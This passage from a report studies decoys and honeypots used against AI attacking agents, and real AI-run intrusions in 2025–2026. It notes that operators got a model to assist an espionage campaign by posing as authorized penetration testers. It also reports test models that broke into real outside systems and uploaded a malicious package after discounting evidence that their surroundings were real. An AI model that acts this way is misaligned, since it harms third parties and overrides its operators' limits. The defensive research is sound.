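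Legitimate users can set off the alarm too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had a valid key in its instructions but opened the debug page anyway, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. An AI assistant fetching drawings for one of the architecture firm's clients could make the same mistake. Ghifiardi's system blocks only the client that used the key, and only for 15 minutes, so the mistake would be an inconvenience, while a permanent ban would be much worse.

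## What happens when the attacker expects decoys?

An attacker can tell an AI agent to watch for decoys by adding one sentence to its instructions. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that the agents tested against Mantis and CHeaT had no such instructions. A warning might help an agent avoid traps, but it might also make the agent doubt real systems and waste effort on them. Researchers first tested the effect of such warnings on people.

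### Warning people about decoys

In the Tularosa study, 139 professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owners' permission, each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines, and for some participants the researchers added 50 decoys, which replied to scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers also told some participants that "there may be deception on the network", whether or not their network had decoys.

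Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed 123 of the participants. One of their measures was how often people tried EternalBlue, an attack on a well-known Windows flaw, against real machines. The last two columns give averages per person:

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines |
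|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys had the clearest effect. People who faced them aimed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for people who didn't. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that contained an address targeted a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so this is about what people would have hit by picking targets at random.

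The evidence for the warning alone is weaker. People who got only the warning reported fewer successes than the control group, but they tried EternalBlue just as often. Warned participants, with or without decoys, took an average of 175 minutes to first attack a real machine, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned participants. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The averages are also only a rough guide, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups together, which can't be right if the groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9.

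The warning changed how people behaved around decoys but didn't make them more careful. Warned participants first touched a decoy after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned ones, and picked twice as many decoys as targets in their main attack program. Some went looking for the trick, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Unwarned participants wasted time repeating attacks that could never work, and often blamed themselves or their tools. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that participants who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

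### The same questionnaire for people and models

In *Honeyquest* (2024), Kahlhofer and colleagues tested people's judgment without building a network. They asked 35 professionals and 12 hacking-competition players to read extracts, such as file listings and web-server replies, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. Participants fell for traps about 37% of the time. Adding traps also cut their chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%.

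For *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the questionnaire to 21 AI models. The models answered 174 questions and made 10,962 decisions, or three answers per model to each question. They fell for 78.5% of the traps and found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. Traps did not significantly reduce the number of real weaknesses the models attacked.

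Prinos and colleagues conclude that models are both better attackers than people and easier to trap. But the models attacked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, while people attacked real weaknesses somewhat more often than traps. Much of the difference could come from models marking more lines. They faced no penalty for marking a line, whereas a real attack uses tokens and may set off an alarm.

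When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still fell for a trap 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%. Some of these cases are understandable. One model correctly flagged two decoy lines and then attacked a different planted line that it thought was real. Another noted that an old software version might be a honeypot but was worth probing anyway, which is reasonable if probing has no downside.

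The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. The test therefore provides little evidence about diversion over a long attack, where AgentSnare did keep agents away from real applications. It better supports Horizon3.ai's advice to use decoys as alarms, since even models that suspected a trap usually targeted a decoy.

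### Telling an agent what to look for

Cordeiro and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark got the opposite result by giving agents specific knowledge. They built an attack system called Rouxii and tested two versions of it on eleven network setups, using the same tools and three models for both. One version had ordinary instructions. The other version's instructions also explained the known signs of common free honeypots and gave a rule for classifying them.

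The ordinary version correctly identified 19% of the honeypots and the informed version 97%, across 1,544 attack reports. For honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, the rates were 11% and 97%. False alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7%. Both versions collected nearly the same evidence, so the ordinary one had usually found signs of a honeypot but failed to identify it.

The 97% measures how well a model can apply a list of known signs to the honeypots on that list, not whether it would recognize a decoy built specially for one company. Still, many defenders use standard honeypots and neglect them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an Internet-wide survey that found 7,605 honeypots, of which 27% had gone 31 months without an update. Published signs could keep identifying those for years.

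An attacker may also recognize a decoy too late. Rouxii had to scan each machine and send it requests before deciding whether it was a decoy. On the open Internet, where automated scanners contact every address, a defender learns little from that contact. Inside the architecture firm's network, the first packet sent to a decoy can raise an alarm. The Tularosa decoys worked this way. An agent that recognizes the decoy a second later saves tokens, but the defender already knows it is there.

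### Dividing a budget among doubtful hosts

An agent with limited money doesn't need to be certain that a host is real. It needs to decide whether the host is worth the next dollar. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, turn this into a formula. A quick check gives each host a score *b* between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks, and *V* measures how serious its known flaw is. The value of attacking the host is then

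value = *b* × *V* − (1 − *b*) × *P*

where *P* is a penalty for the money an agent typically loses on a decoy. Xie and colleagues set *P* at 0.438. For a serious flaw with *V* = 0.9, a host that scores 0.8 for genuineness has a value of 0.63, while one that scores 0.3 has a value of −0.04, so the agent skips it. The agent also lowers a host's value as it spends money there, which makes it move on from hosts that are proving difficult. If it gets in, it runs a second check and leaves if the host looks fake.

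The Penn State team tested this on 12 real hosts and 8 decoys. The attacker ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that could break into only four of the real hosts. With $5 to spend, the attacker confirmed 3.7 real hosts using this method, 3.0 when it divided the money equally and 2.3 when it chose hosts at random. With $1, all three methods did equally badly. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

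Decoys accounted for little of the difference, since all three methods lost only about $0.20 of the $5 to them. Giving up on expensive real hosts mattered far more than spotting decoys. Removing the first check reduced the total to 3.3 real hosts, and removing the second reduced it to 2.7, but removing the rule that made the agent move on from expensive hosts reduced it to 0.3.

The first check caught half the decoys and rejected no real hosts. The second made no mistakes, which cut the agent's average loss on each decoy it entered from $0.50 to $0.04. However, it relied partly on a network restriction that Xie and colleagues applied to every decoy and to none of the real hosts. The check would be much less reliable against a company that restricts its real servers the same way.

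A small example shows when decoys become expensive. Suppose an agent spends $13 on each host it investigates, the earlier estimate for one web application, and that checking a host first is free. Let *q* be the share of hosts that are decoys, *m* the share of decoys the check misses and *f* the share of real hosts it wrongly rejects. The cost per real host investigated is

$13 × [1 + *qm* / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))]

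The table compares an agent that checks nothing with two that have the error rates of Xie and colleagues' first check and of the informed version of Rouxii:

| Share of decoys | No check | Catches 50%, rejects no real hosts | Catches 97%, rejects 0.7% of real hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16.25 | $14.63 | $13.10 |
| 50% | $26.00 | $19.50 | $13.39 |
| 90% | $130.00 | $71.50 | $16.53 |

Decoys make an attack expensive only if they greatly outnumber real machines and the agent can't recognize them. If the agent uses the best check for spotting decoys, nine decoys for every real host add $3.53 to its costs.

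Mistaking real hosts for decoys adds little to this cost but can make the attack fail. If the best check rejected 20% of real hosts instead of 0.7%, the cost with equal numbers of decoys and real hosts would rise by just ten cents. But if only one host led to the firm's drawings, the agent would have a 20% chance of skipping it.

More decoys also make an alarm more likely. An agent that fails to recognize 3% of decoys has a 60% chance of investigating at least one out of 30, if its mistakes are independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent when all 30 decoys run the same software, so a defender does better with several kinds of decoy.

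### Decoys run by a language model

Standard honeypots are easy to recognize partly because their replies are limited. A language model can invent a reply to almost any request, but the defender then has to pay for tokens too. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides' costs. It used five inexpensive models to imitate 16 web applications and tested these imitations against four AI agents. The agents knew they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

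On average, the agents recognized the model-run honeypots 24% of the time. They recognized simple honeypots with fixed rules in the great majority of cases and left them sooner, after an average of 31 requests compared with 79 for the model-run ones. One agent, Gemini CLI, recognized the model-run honeypots more often than the others did, but it also called real applications honeypots at a similar rate, so its suspicions did little to distinguish the two.

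An agent usually cost more to run than the honeypot it was attacking, 3.5 times as much on average, but an agent using the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash cost less than some of the honeypots. The amounts were small because Vero and colleagues limited each agent to $10 per application.

Giving the honeypot extra tasks made it easier to recognize. When Vero and colleagues told it to persuade attackers that the application was secure, conversations grew to 102 requests, but recognition rose to 45%. When they told it to give hidden instructions to the attacking model, recognition rose to 50% and conversations shrank to 49 requests.

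Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that AI agents are the right opponents for model-run honeypots, because simple scripts don't justify the expense and skilled people see through the imitation. Honeyval supports this argument for attackers who have only a general warning about decoys. Rouxii found a much higher recognition rate, but it used different honeypots and gave the attacker a list of signs to look for. An attacker could try to compile a similar list for model-run honeypots.

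### Does suspicion cost an agent anything?

Bridges and colleagues argue that honeypots slow attackers even without catching them, because an attacker will want to check whether a target is real before using a valuable secret technique on it. An AI agent can check with little effort, but it still has a reason to do so, because trying an unknown flaw on a decoy reveals the flaw to the defender.

In Honeyval, warning agents about honeypots did not reduce their average success rate against real targets. Vero and colleagues had the same four agents attack real, vulnerable versions of the 16 applications, and the success rate averaged 75% without the warning and 79% with it. One agent improved by 14 percentage points and two got slightly worse, so there was no clear pattern.

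Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, ran ten models 951 times in a test account on Amazon's cloud and told some of the agents that deception might be present. It found that the warning had a large effect. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, reports that warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. According to hrbrmstr, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell especially far.

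The difference may come from how many choices the agents had. In Honeyval's test, each agent had one real application and one assigned goal, so a suspicious agent could only carry on or give up. In Tracebit's cloud account, agents could try many routes, and some of the passwords and files they found were decoys. An agent that avoided anything doubtful could easily avoid the route that worked. This is a guess, because the two tests also used different models, instructions and targets.

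Suspicion of decoys can lead an agent to give up on real targets. In a later experiment, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. The cost per host barely reflects these wrong rejections.

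A false report is more specific than a general warning, and stronger models may check it. Even when Tracebit combined the report with eight other traps, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit also says more capable models have been harder to deceive. An agent that already expects decoys might believe the report because it fits that expectation, or might doubt the report too.

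Cox points out that defenders don't write the attacker's instructions, so they can't put the warning there. They could easily say on a login page that the network contains decoys, and this could be true. But an agent may treat a notice from its target differently from an instruction from its operator, and the experiments with warnings put them only in the operator's instructions.

### Working out which model is attacking

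The fake report worked better on some models than traps in general worked on Astra, so knowing which model is attacking might help a defender choose better traps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents decoys built to identify the attacking model. Pasquini also worked on Mantis, which relied on the agent obeying planted instructions. The new decoys instead require the agent to do some ordinary work to get what it is looking for.

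Decoys can also help identify the model behind an attack. For example, one fake service holds passwords for other machines but requires a written record of the proposed change before it releases them. Models differ in the wording and details they use, so a program compares the text with samples from known models. Some decoys also ask the agent to name its model when it connects, and agents often answer truthfully. Together, these methods identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other tests, based on how the agent's control program handles delays and secrets, identified the correct program out of four 92% of the time.

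When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models. Comparing the writing with that of known models always picks the closest one, so it would mislabel a new model that didn't give its name. An agent that recognizes the decoy and leaves without using it may still set off an alarm, but it gives the defender no writing to compare.

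## How did AI agents get into real networks in 2025 and 2026?

In the tests of concealment, researchers chose the target, the starting point and usually the flaw, whereas real attackers choose their own. In the AI-run intrusions that companies and governments have described since November 2025, agents mostly got in through flawed web services that anyone on the Internet could reach, or by logging in with stolen credentials. Hiding some of those services could have protected them, because only staff or business partners needed them, but hiding a service does much less against stolen credentials.

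### The espionage campaign of 2025

GTG-1002, an espionage group, connected Claude Code to its own control program and used it to attack about 30 organizations, getting into a few of them. Anthropic reported the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried the passwords it found. The operators got the model to cooperate by posing as a security firm doing authorized tests.

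*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) repeats Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's work autonomously. That estimate doesn't show who was in charge. By Anthropic's account, people stepped in at four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation. Claude also reported some passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results.

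Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flawed services a silent port could have covered.

### An attack program that anyone can download

Most of the later cases involve ARTEX, the attack program that Roh and colleagues diverted to shadow copies in the laboratory. A Chinese developer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarizes research by the cloud-security company Wiz, explains how it works. The operator supplies a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, other agents run tools such as Nmap, and the results go into a shared map of the target.

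ARTEX has no language model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that operators mostly connect it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable and have no visible safeguards when the operator presents the attack as a penetration test. Anthropic could shut down GTG-1002's accounts, but as Vehent points out, nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own machines.

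ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on October 8, after users had made more than 12,000 copies. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live ARTEX control panels open to the Internet in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The counts may not be comparable, and some panels probably belong to legitimate testers.

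Check Point saw inside some of these panels and found that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) instead emphasizes how ARTEX sped up work that attackers were already doing, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords, and names six groups that used it this way.

### The South Korean banks

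An attacker using ARTEX took customer data from several South Korean financial firms between late September and early October 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports a total of seven institutions and at least 68,000 people affected. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists five banks with breaches and two more that detected attempts but confirmed no leak. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank reported 119, and Hana Bank reported 89.

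According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server that hosted ARTEX and an open folder containing Chinese-language instructions for a model to carry out the attacks. CrowdStrike concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find flaws and break into particular services, and asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that might buy the data. A person wrote the instructions and tried to arrange the sale, while ARTEX did much of the technical work. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that a week after the attacks came to light, police were still examining whether one person or an organized group was responsible.

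The attacker got into one bank through a service that lets loan brokers check the progress of an application, and into another through a system that supports employees who work on their phones. According to Vehent, both had the same old flaw, where the server returned a record to anyone who supplied its number without checking whether that person was allowed to see it. If the architecture firm's website had this flaw, a client looking at drawing 1041 could change the number to 1042 and see the drawing of somebody else's house.

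The employee system is the best candidate for single-packet authorization (SPA) among all these cases, because the bank knows who its employees are and can put a key on each phone. An agent without a key could not have tested the system for flaws. The broker service is harder to hide, because the bank would have to give keys to many outside firms and cancel them when brokers leave. In both cases, anyone with a key could still have exploited the flaw. A server-side check on who may see each record would have stopped the attack without hiding anything.

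Decoys might also have worked here. The requests came from dozens of addresses, and Vehent notes that none of them looked unusual by itself. But if a bank plants fake customer records, an attacker who works through record numbers in bulk will eventually request one, and no honest broker has a reason to open it.

Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor whom Lee interviewed, said the attackers came in through supporting networks, which have weaker security than the banks' core systems. The FBI describes a similar pattern across ARTEX attacks generally. It says ARTEX does well against targets such as partner and supplier portals, employee applications and old services, because they get less attention than a company's main products. Many of these have a known set of users, so SPA could cover them if somebody at the company remembers that they exist.

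### Storm-0940 and the backup supplier

Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. In the four days up to October 14, 2026, it tried to guess the passwords for 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organizations, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. It made more than 151,000 attempts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and none succeeded.

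An ordinary limit on wrong passwords stopped most of the attempts. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, which means the system had stopped accepting passwords for that account. If that share holds for all 151,000 attempts, the system checked only about 3,000 guesses, or roughly nine per account. Concealment played no part, since Microsoft's login page is public.

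The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data out of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, so customers had given it broad access to their tenants. A tenant is one customer's separate part of a shared cloud service, with its own users and files. Storm-0940 had stolen credentials for the backup service, and its agents used them to log in to customers' tenants as the backup application, which didn't require any employee to type a password or approve anything. In some tenants the agents then mapped the accounts, added their own credentials so they could return, and changed who held privileged roles.

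Across the wider campaign, Greig reports, the group several times gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization, though most of its targeting failed. According to Microsoft, the group's agents were able to "reach" over 2,250 tenants, trying to sign in 2,900 times a minute. At that rate, they could have tried every tenant once in about 47 seconds. The rate is ambiguous, though, because Kapko gives it both for the ConnectWise campaign and for the failed guessing before it. The FBI later made a stronger claim in an alert, that the compromise "enabled access" to those tenants. Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group actually compromised, and a successful login doesn't always lead to theft.

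Hiding their servers would not have protected ConnectWise's customers. Suppose the architecture firm keeps its file server behind SPA but stores its email and contracts in Microsoft 365, with Cloud Backup connected. The agents would have logged in to Microsoft's cloud through a connection the firm had approved and read the contracts there, without ever contacting the file server. The firm could have limited the damage only by giving the backup service less access, or by noticing quickly that the service was changing people's roles, which a backup program has no reason to do.

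The four days of failed guessing may have had little to do with the later route through a supplier, although the order of events looks like displacement. The eight organizations were not necessarily ConnectWise customers, and the group could have stolen the backup credentials weeks earlier.

### Reading a website before attacking it

Wiz also watched an attacker use ARTEX against software vendors throughout October. The attacker's activity overlapped with Storm-0940's. IntelFusions reports that within minutes of contacting a site, the agent downloaded the code the site sends to every visitor's browser, along with settings files and technical documentation that the vendor had left public. Some vendors had also published source maps, which make compressed code readable again. The agent found the names of internal functions in these maps and started calling the functions.

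A vendor can easily remove its source maps, which makes its internal functions harder to find. But the functions remain reachable, and an agent can still try to guess their names. Some of the agent's sessions lasted 24 to 30 hours.

The agent was equally persistent with logins. When a login page began limiting attempts, the agent moved to another login point on the same server. After a defender blocked one of its addresses, the attacker had a new one within minutes. A limit therefore has to cover every route into an account, as the lockouts at Microsoft apparently did. Despite this persistence, most of the attempts on the vendors failed.

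Changing the servers' addresses would have made little difference, because the login pages have public names. Lures like AgentSnare's seem more promising, because AgentSnare puts some of its pointers in a site's public code, the first place this agent looked.

### Many victims at once

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked attacker that used ARTEX. It may be the same group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, since the two companies name groups independently. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations, with confirmed activity inside nine. That is a success rate of under 5%, though CrowdStrike may have missed some intrusions.

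Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, adds that the campaign took 11 days and covered at least 14 countries. Trent describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents that shared what they learned, switched paths when blocked and avoided computers running modern security software. In one intrusion the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. That is 14 times the limit in AISI's exercises, but it would cost about $17 at the $1.19 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about $1,190 at the older Anthropic models' rate. A state can easily afford either amount. A concealment method that works by using up tokens would have to use up far more than any that researchers have tested to hinder an attacker like this.

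Wiz has followed a separate campaign that it calls ARTEX-Harvester. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) links it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, open file storage and login systems in parallel. Almost every request came from a different home or office Internet connection, and one target received requests from more than 220 addresses. That is a serious problem for the shadow copies that Roh and colleagues tested, because a router that identified visitors by address would have treated nearly every request as coming from a new visitor.

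McCarthy and Ramati describe one success in detail. The attacker used stolen credentials for a company's code repositories to read its private code. It then moved to the automated system that builds and tests the company's software. The company's cloud account trusted that system, so the attacker could use it to collect more passwords and keys. In parallel, the attacker used a login token stolen from one of the company's running applications to take full control of a group of servers.

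If this company ran its own repository server, SPA might have kept the thief out of the code, because the thief would have needed the SPA key as well as the stolen credentials. But many companies keep their code on a public service that accepts logins from anywhere, and SPA can't hide such a service. SPA would also have failed if the credentials came from a developer's laptop that also held the key.

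The attack was not stealthy. The agents put words such as "pentest" and "recon" in the names of things they created. McCarthy and Ramati say that Wiz's existing detection rules caught the activity without having to identify the attacker as an AI. Wiz sells those rules, and detection didn't prevent this theft, but the case supports the idea that agents leave plenty of signs for defenders to notice. The FBI makes the same observation and adds that the attacks may finish before defenders can coordinate a response.

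### Agents that left their test

In some cases nobody meant to attack a real company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four such cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the Internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

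The people who set these tasks did not intend to harm outside systems, so humans directed the break-ins less than in the criminal cases. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Properly isolating the test network would have prevented this, but hiding the repository would not have, because public repositories exist to accept packages from developers worldwide.

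### Attacks that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of AI-run attacks. Victims rarely announce that an attack failed, and they can't report one they never noticed. Those that disclose a break-in, as the AI-hosting company Hugging Face did in July 2026, decide how much to tell. Microsoft and Wiz did report that most attempts failed, but they covered only attackers they were already following.

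The sample also over-represents careless attackers. CrowdStrike found ARTEX behind the bank attacks because the attacker left files in open folders. Check Point could study operators' control panels because, according to McCarthy and Ramati, ARTEX shipped with its panel open to the Internet and many operators never locked it. An attacker who locked the panel and removed the labels from the agents' work might pass for an ordinary criminal. McCarthy and Ramati also count twenty related incidents that companies disclosed in about three weeks after the end of October, but some of that rise could come from security companies looking harder for AI-run attacks.

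The biggest gap in the evidence on concealment is the lack of data on companies that attackers passed over. When a silent port keeps an agent out, there is no incident to report. Suppose nine in ten victims had left their remote logins open. If nine in ten of all companies do the same, hiding logins made no difference. If only half do, the companies that hid their logins had one ninth the risk of those that didn't. We can't tell which is true from lists of victims without also surveying other companies.

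The cases are enough to judge each known way in. The last column of the table gives the author's assessment, which nobody has tested. In that column, "hiding" means making a service unreachable to anyone without a key, as SPA does.

| Case | How the attacker found the way in | How it got in | What people did | Would hiding have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude mapped organizations that people had picked | Software flaws and passwords | Chose targets and approved main steps | Perhaps, where only known users needed the service |
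| South Korean bank, employee system | ARTEX searched for flaws | Server didn't check who could see a record | Wrote instructions and tried to sell the data | Probably |
| South Korean bank, broker service | ARTEX searched for flaws | Server didn't check who could see a record | Wrote instructions and tried to sell the data | Possibly, if every broker had a key |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | Public Microsoft login | It didn't; lockouts stopped it | Set the goal; later role unclear | No, the login has to stay public |
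| ConnectWise customers | Supplier's existing connections | Stolen backup credentials | Set the goal; later role unclear | No |
| Software vendors, October 2026 | ARTEX read public web code | Mostly failed | Set the goal; later role unclear | Only for internal functions, not customer logins |
| ARTEX-Harvester's described success | Tried many routes in parallel | Stolen repository credentials and a stolen application token | Set the goal; later role unclear | Perhaps the repository route, if the company ran its own server and the thief had no key |
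| Claude Mythos 5's uploaded package | Test network connected to the Internet by mistake | Upload to a public repository | Set the test task; intended no real attack | No |

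## Does hiding a service remove an attack or move it elsewhere?

Single-packet authorization (SPA) might have kept ARTEX out of the South Korean bank's employee system. But the attacker had several banks to choose from and could look for other ways into each one. If an attacker blocked by a hidden service always moves to another route or bank, hiding the service adds only the difference in effort between the first route and the next easiest.

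### The cheapest way in

Suppose an attacker wants the architecture firm's drawings and has three ways to get them. Breaking in through the firm's remote-access gateway, which is reachable by anyone on the Internet, costs $2,000. Logging in to the firm's cloud storage with a stolen password costs $3,000. Taking over the firm's backup supplier costs $100,000. These figures are invented, and each is the cost per successful compromise, including failed attempts.

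An attacker who knows the prices pays the lowest one available:

| The firm's defences | Gateway | Stolen password | Supplier | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $3,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Hidden gateway | Closed | $3,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Strong sign-in for cloud storage | $2,000 | Closed | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | Closed | Closed | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Hiding the gateway adds $1,000 to the attacker's costs. Strong sign-in adds nothing by itself, because attacking through the gateway is still cheaper. Together, the two measures add $98,000. Hiding the gateway is therefore worth much more to a company that has already closed the other cheap routes.

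An extra $1,000 deters an attacker only if it makes the attack cost more than the drawings would sell for. At a total cost of $3,000, an attacker who can sell them for $2,500 would lose money and has no reason to continue, but one who can sell them for $50,000 will buy the password.

Hiding a service may move only some attacks elsewhere, because attackers may have no other affordable way into some firms. Suppose criminals have working passwords for only 40 of 100 similar firms, no attacker will pay more than $10,000 per firm, and breaking in through a supplier costs more than that. If all 100 firms hide their gateways, attackers can still use the passwords to break into those 40, but the other 60 are safe.

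AI can make hiding a gateway less valuable even if it never finds the gateway. If AI cuts the cost of every attack route by 90%, hiding the gateway adds $100 to the attacker's cost instead of $1,000.

### Locks, cameras and bank cards

Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is usually partial. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as better locks and street lighting. It found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite in 27%, with crime also falling in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. Where the data allowed a full accounting, the measures generally prevented more crime than they displaced.

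Displacement also depends on how many potential victims are protected. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars. If only a few firms hide their gateways, those firms may benefit while the total number of attacks stays the same.

Bank card fraud is closer to computer intrusion. British banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN in the mid-2000s, which made it harder to use a stolen card in a shop. According to industry figures, losses on lost and stolen cards fell from £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008. Over the same years, losses from purchases made online, by phone or by post rose from £151 million to £328 million. Total card fraud was £505 million in 2004. It fell at first, rose to £610 million in 2008, and then fell to £365 million in 2010 as banks and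 shops improved their other defences. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the online fraud would probably have happened anyway.

Criminals' particular skills are one reason displacement is partial. A burglar who can force a window may not know how to forge a cheque. An AI agent has fewer such limits, because the same model can look for software flaws, try passwords and write a deceptive email. The operator of the ARTEX-Harvester campaign already tried several routes in parallel. AI attackers may therefore switch more readily than studies of human offenders suggest, but nobody has measured this.

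### How intrusions begin

Two annual surveys track how attackers get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, insurers and security firms. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. The table includes figures from their previous editions:

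| Route | Verizon, Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Verizon, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | Mandiant, 2024 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | 20% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Suppliers and other third parties | 30% | 48% | – | 5% |
| Insiders misusing access | 7% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

The figures for third-party breaches differ so much because Verizon and Mandiant define them differently. Verizon includes breaches through a flaw in a product the victim bought, so an attack on a faulty gateway can count as both an exploited flaw and a third-party breach. Mandiant counts only cases in which the attacker got into one organization and used that access to reach another. Verizon's insider figures cover deliberate misuse but not mistakes.

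The share attributed to exploited flaws rose by more than half in Verizon's data, while in Mandiant's it barely changed from its 2023 level of 38%. The share attributed to stolen credentials fell in both surveys. However, Verizon's 13% counts only breaches that began with stolen credentials, and attackers used them at some point in 39% of breaches.

Hiding servers matters less for companies that keep their data in the cloud. SecurityWeek reports that only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated began with an exploited flaw. Deceptive phone calls accounted for 23%, third parties for 17%, stolen credentials for 16%, deceptive emails for 15% and insiders for 14%.

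### Why a changing share doesn't prove displacement

The share of breaches that start with stolen passwords can fall even if no attacker stops using them, so Verizon's figures don't by themselves show that attackers switched from passwords to software flaws. If 22 of 100 breaches start with stolen passwords one year and 22 of 170 the next, the share drops from 22% to 13% because breaches by other routes have increased.

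The number of stolen-credential breaches in Verizon's data may well have risen between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though their share fell from 22% to 13%. ASIS International gives 12,195 breaches for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition has over 22,000, partly because Verizon added contributors and collected more data on public extortion campaigns. The 13% applies to 19,905 breaches, which makes about 2,590 involving stolen credentials. The earlier 22% can't have been more than about 2,680 breaches, and was probably nearer 2,200, because it was calculated from a total that excluded errors and insider misuse.

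Verizon also added a category called "pretexting", in which an attacker uses an invented story to talk someone into helping. It now counts some cases there that it would once have counted as stolen credentials. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

Attackers had another reason to use more software flaws. The typical organization had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those under attack, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Having more flaws open for longer would attract more attacks even if passwords were as easy to steal as before.

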